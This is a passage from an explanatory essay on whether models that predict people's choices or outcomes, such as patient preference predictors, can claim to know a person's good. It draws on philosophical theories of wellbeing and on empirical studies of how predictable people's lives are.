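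Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may be useful when a patient has left no instructions, but they want developers to put more effort into helping people record their decisions in advance. Ballantyne and Style suggest using a predictor to do this, an idea that Earp and colleagues welcome. A personalised predictor would draft an advance directive for someone who is still well, and she would correct and approve it. The prediction would then become her own choice, and developers could learn from her corrections where the model had gone wrong. But the draft would also be a default, like the employees' pension plans, and if she approved it without reading it, her signature would be very little evidence of what she wanted.

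## Whether an accurate predictor can claim to know a person's good

Correctly predicting that Hannah Jones would refuse a heart transplant wouldn't have shown that refusing was good for her. What a correct prediction shows about a person's good depends on what that good consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers usually divide the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

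### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

Hedonists think a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If they are right, her choices are evidence about her good only when she chooses what she will enjoy most, and people don't always try to do that. Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you believed they were real. Many people say they wouldn't plug in. A predictor could forecast their refusal perfectly, but a hedonist would have to say that refusing was a mistake.

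Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This view owes some of its popularity to revealed preference. Accurate predictions of her choices seem most relevant on this view, although the examples of the smart pantry and the poker player show how far choices and wants can differ.

Desire theorists also have to decide which desires count. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more every morning. The supply is free and endless, so an addict can satisfy the desire every day. Anyone could predict that he will take the drug tomorrow, but few people would say that each dose makes his life better. A desire theorist can answer that the addict's wish not to be an addict matters more, because it concerns his life as a whole.

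That answer doesn't help with someone who knows too little to form the right wishes. A young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood can remain a monk or work outside as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other two lives would be like, so he stays. His choice is easy to predict, but he might have had a better life as a gardener. So some desire theorists look instead at what a person would want if fully informed.

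According to objective list theories, things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people, and not merely because people enjoy or want them. A predictor might correctly forecast that a man will neglect his friends, but its accuracy would be no evidence that neglecting them is good for him. Critics call these theories elitist because they imply that something can benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a mixed view, on which friendship benefits only those who want or enjoy it. On that view, a predictor of choices would supply only part of the evidence about someone's good.

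### What Lonnie would want if he knew more

The philosopher Peter Railton developed an informed-desire account of a person's good in a 1986 essay, reprinted in Railton (2003), *Facts, Values, and Norms*. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't realise it, and milk would make him feel worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who reasons perfectly and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. What is good for Lonnie is, roughly, whatever Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek.

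Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, is advising Lonnie rather than choosing for himself. A wine expert might pick a bottle for her own dinner that she wouldn't recommend to a beginner. So even a complete record of what well-informed people choose for themselves would be the wrong evidence. A predictor would need to know what those people would want for someone in Lonnie's position, with his tastes and his upset stomach.

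Suppose a woman makes 100 yes-or-no choices and, if she were fully informed, would want herself to choose differently in 10 of them. A perfect predictor of her behaviour would be right about all 100 choices but match her informed wants in only 90. A predictor that always matched her informed wants would be only 90% accurate about her behaviour. A developer who kept the one that predicted her behaviour more accurately would discard the better guide to her good.

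This problem would remain even if someone solved the inversion problem and could infer people's actual wants from their behaviour, because Lonnie does want the milk.

We can sometimes observe what people choose after learning more. Researchers could tell half of a group of unwell travellers about dehydration and see how many switch from milk to water. A predictor trained on the results could estimate what a traveller who had not been told would choose if he knew. That estimate would be much better evidence about his good than his shopping history, but it would cover only the effect of that one fact. Lonnie-Plus knows every relevant fact, and nobody has ever chosen in that condition, so we would have no results against which to check a predictor's forecasts of such choices.

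### Wants that have adjusted to circumstances

More information may not help if a person's circumstances have shaped what she wants. In the fable, a fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. Keeping them from him would then frustrate no desire, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster (2016) called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983. He asked why we should judge whether a society is just by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants adjust to what they can get.

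Sen similarly worried about measuring poverty by happiness, because someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may have learned to be pleased with very little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to people whom injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has led not to want items on her list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health. Unlike Elster, she needs an objective standard to identify such cases.

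Robeyns's *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* cites Tania Burchardt's research on people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. A predictor could use past deprivation to forecast this choice, and the stronger the influence, the more accurate the predictor would be. Its accuracy would then partly reflect the injustice that makes these teenagers' choices a doubtful guide to their good.

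Robeyns also warns against finding adaptive preferences where there are none. A girl who leaves school to support her family may still want to study, and an outsider may fail to recognise a way of living well in another culture. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that whether they are depends on how the person herself appraises them. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming may be delighted with her new sport or merely resigned to it. Her visits to the pool could look the same either way, so someone would have to ask her how she feels about swimming.

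### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices change what a person wants. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, describes being invited to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is fabulous, but they say you can't know what it is like until you are one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives parenthood as a real example. A woman deciding whether to have a child doesn't know what it will be like for her, and having one may profoundly change what she cares about.

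Suppose a woman now values her independence above almost everything, but would value her child far more if she became a mother. Each version of her might approve of her own life and be sorry to lose it. Correctly predicting that she will have a child doesn't settle which set of values should count. Nor does predicting that she will be satisfied afterwards, since everyone who becomes a vampire in Paul's thought experiment is satisfied too. According to the review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Paul's solution is to ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like, even if it turns out to be unpleasant.

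In *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), the psychologist Paul Bloom says that his main disagreement with L. A. Paul is about how far data on other people should inform decisions such as whether to become a vampire, have children or try durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Data seem useful for durian. If nine out of ten people with your tastes hate it, you will probably hate it too, and trying it won't change what you care about. Parents' satisfaction is harder to interpret, because their values may have changed when they had children. Gupta (2026), in *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, describes chatbots that play a user's older self to help with hard decisions. These chatbots don't avoid the difficulty, because nobody has data from the user's older self.

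### Predicting outcomes instead of choices

A predictor's owner could accept all these objections and stop trying to learn people's good from their choices. She could instead train the predictor on what happened to people after they chose, such as whether they were satisfied, regretted the decision or became ill. It would then estimate how a new person would fare under each option. She could rely on it without knowing why an option is good for someone, just as a sailor can rely on a barometer to warn of storms without knowing any meteorology.

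Railton thinks people learn about their own good in much this way. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a familiar 7-Up sign, buys a bottle and gradually recovers. After several trips he wants clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad, though he may never find out that he was dehydrated. A predictor trained on outcomes could learn this from thousands of travellers' records. It wouldn't need to observe Lonnie-Plus, because anyone can ask Lonnie whether he feels better.

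In *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024) similarly propose adapting the patient preference predictor for patients who can't speak for themselves, so that it forecasts how a patient would rate her quality of life after a treatment. They argue that doctors who could forecast her rating with reasonable certainty would know whether she would want the treatment.

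To see how feasible this is, Balch and colleagues reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict patients' own reports of things like pain, mobility and satisfaction. Most of the patients had undergone joint or spinal surgery. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had noticeably improved, the studies' best scores averaged 0.78. Given one patient who improved and one who didn't, a model with this score would pick out the one who improved 78% of the time. Balch and colleagues call the overall performance poor to moderate. Patients' own reports from before treatment were among the most useful information for prediction, well ahead of demographic facts.

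Predicting quality of life from patients' reports could help someone who is deciding whether to have a knee replacement. It is much less help with S, because all the reports came from patients who could fill in a questionnaire. Patients also don't always want a treatment that is predicted to give them a good quality of life. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion that would restore her to excellent health.

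### Where the barometer comparison breaks down

The sailor only wants to know whether a storm is coming, but a patient wants to know what difference an operation would make. Suppose 80% of people who had the operation were satisfied a year later, compared with 60% of those who declined it. If surgeons mostly operated on people who were fit enough to do well anyway, the operation may have made no difference. A randomised trial could test this, but all the studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed used past data. A model trained only on people who had surgery can't show how they would have done without it.

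Meteorologists can also check whether the storm arrived, but checking whether someone's life went well requires a theory of wellbeing. The choice of training data therefore implicitly favours one theory. Mood ratings fit hedonism, and health data fit objective list theories. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories are really desire theories about a person's life as a whole, so ratings of life satisfaction may not be neutral either.

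A predictor trained on reported satisfaction would recommend Nozick's experience machine if its users said they were happy, and might fail to detect anything wrong in the life of Sen's hungry person who has learned to expect little. Regret is no more reliable as a measure, because people judge a past decision knowing how it turned out. Balch and colleagues found no study that corrected for this hindsight bias.

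Developers can reduce the problem by using several outcomes together. If people who drink water recover faster, enjoy the day more and don't regret it, then water was probably good for them on nearly any theory of a person's good. Outcome-trained predictors are most credible in cases like Lonnie's, where the theories agree, and are much less useful to the woman deciding whether to have a child.

### How predictable lives are

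Outcomes several years ahead have also proved hard to predict. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, using a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and its level of material hardship. They could train their models on the actual outcomes for half the families, and 160 teams submitted predictions for the rest.

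The organisers scored the predictions as follows:

R² = 1 − (total squared error of the predictions ÷ total squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every family. At 0.05, it was about 2.5% smaller.

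A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The variables were the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, so combining them improved them little.

Researchers had published more than 750 articles using the same data, so they seemed to understand these families' lives. Salganik and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the mismatch between this apparent understanding and the poor predictions: researchers may understand less than they thought, prediction may be a poor measure of understanding, or existing theories may be correct but not explain why lives are so hard to predict. None of these supports the claim that a large file on a child is enough to forecast her life.

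Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen models did no better than predicting the average. The median advantage over a single-variable model was 0.01. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62, but the child's sex and relative height at age nine were enough to predict it that well.

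These results are limited because Cantrell and colleagues didn't test newer methods, such as models trained in advance on many different tables of data, and because few of the outcomes measured wellbeing directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the original challenge shows only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, not that lives are inherently unpredictable.

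Good advice also doesn't always require good forecasts of individual lives. A doctor can't say when a particular smoker will die, but studies of what smoking does give her excellent evidence that stopping would improve his chances of living longer.

Research on who will have a child provides a better-controlled test, because chance sets a limit that researchers can partly estimate. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of new parents that a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1. These are the results for people who had taken part in a detailed survey:

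| What the prediction uses | F1 |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, children, partner and education | 0.25 |
| Only whether and when the person intends to have a child | 0.64 |
| The best model with all the survey data | 0.76 |
| Estimated limit set by chance | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The limit comes from a simulation of how long couples take to conceive and how often pregnancies and contraception fail. The simulation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner, so the real limit is probably lower.

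Another group of models used government records on the whole population, with about four million people in the training data. The best scored 0.59. Births were less common in that dataset, which lowers the score, but the model also made larger errors than the best survey model when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people. When they removed people's intentions from two of the survey models, performance dropped sharply. So asking people directly supplied information that the models couldn't get from the rest of the survey. This is a good argument for asking people about their plans, but even a perfect forecast of births wouldn't show who would be better off as a parent.

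### What an owner could claim

Suppose a company has a predictor trained on outcomes and wants to influence whether a woman has a knee operation. The company might claim that the operation will probably go well for her, that it knows the operation is good for her, or that it understands her good.

To say that the operation will probably go well, the company needs forecasts that match what happens. About 80% of the patients it gives an 80% chance of doing well should do well. Only 24 of the 68 studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed checked this, but the results were generally good. The company would also have to say what it means by "well" and how similar patients do without surgery. It could then make the claim without knowing why the operation helps.

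Knowing that the operation is good for her doesn't require understanding why either, at least on reliabilist theories, which roughly treat knowledge as true belief from a reliable source. Railton adopts a standard of this kind. A traveller who has learned from many trips that clear drinks help him recover can know that they are good for him, even if he has never heard of dehydration. But an 80% chance isn't enough for knowledge, just as someone with a raffle ticket doesn't know that she will win if 80% of the tickets win. The company would need a much more reliable predictor and good grounds for treating its outcome measure as a measure of her good. It might have both for simple medical choices, but the scores from the Fragile Families Challenge are far from good enough.

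Understanding takes more. The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that someone who understands why something is so can explain it in her own words and work out what would follow if the facts were different. Stephen Grimm similarly connects understanding with grasping what depends on what. Catherine Elgin thinks understanding can include useful simplifications that aren't strictly true, such as the ideal gas model in physics, so a rough picture of a person could be enough. To understand the woman's good, the company would have to know what matters to her and how a better knee would affect it. If she wants the operation so that she can carry her grandson upstairs, the company should recognize that moving to a home without stairs might serve her as well.

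A model's complexity doesn't rule this out. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it represents, which she calls link uncertainty. One of her examples is a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins ended up segregated, which showed how people's preferences about their neighbours could segregate a city. Showing that they had done so anywhere required evidence about real residents, some of which researchers later found.

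By the same reasoning, the company could learn something about wellbeing from a model that nobody can follow step by step, if separate evidence confirmed the causes it identified. The company might infer from the model that long commutes make people miserable, and an experiment with home working might support this. But the company would then understand commuters in general, and a particular woman may value her train journey because it is the only hour when she can read without interruption.

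The claim about probability is enough to justify advice, provided the company says which outcome it predicted and how likely that outcome is. She can then add what the model lacks, such as how much she dreads surgery or what she wants to be able to do afterwards. Understanding her would improve the advice, because the company could then suggest the bungalow. It could also tell when a change in her life had made its forecast irrelevant, as the free nursing home place might for Grandpa.

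None of the three claims is enough to justify overriding her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone can think friendship is good for everybody and still oppose forcing anyone to make friends. Running one's own life may also be part of a person's good, in which case overriding her does some harm even when it leads to a better outcome.

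Interfering with someone's choice sometimes seems right. If a barista notices that the coffee labels have been swapped, he should stop a man who is avoiding caffeine from drinking his "decaf". The barista is justified because he knows what the man is trying to do. If the man wanted caffeine, a forecast that he would sleep better without the coffee wouldn't justify taking it from him. S's case is different because she has no present choice to override. A forecast of how she would fare can reasonably count towards a decision about her best interests, along with what her family know about her.

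The woman with the bad knee can choose for herself, and Railton expects people to judge their own interests better than third parties do, other things being equal. A company that wanted to overrule her would at least have to show, by a standard patients would accept, that they do better when it decides than when they decide for themselves. None of the 68 studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed examined whether using the predictions changed patients' care.
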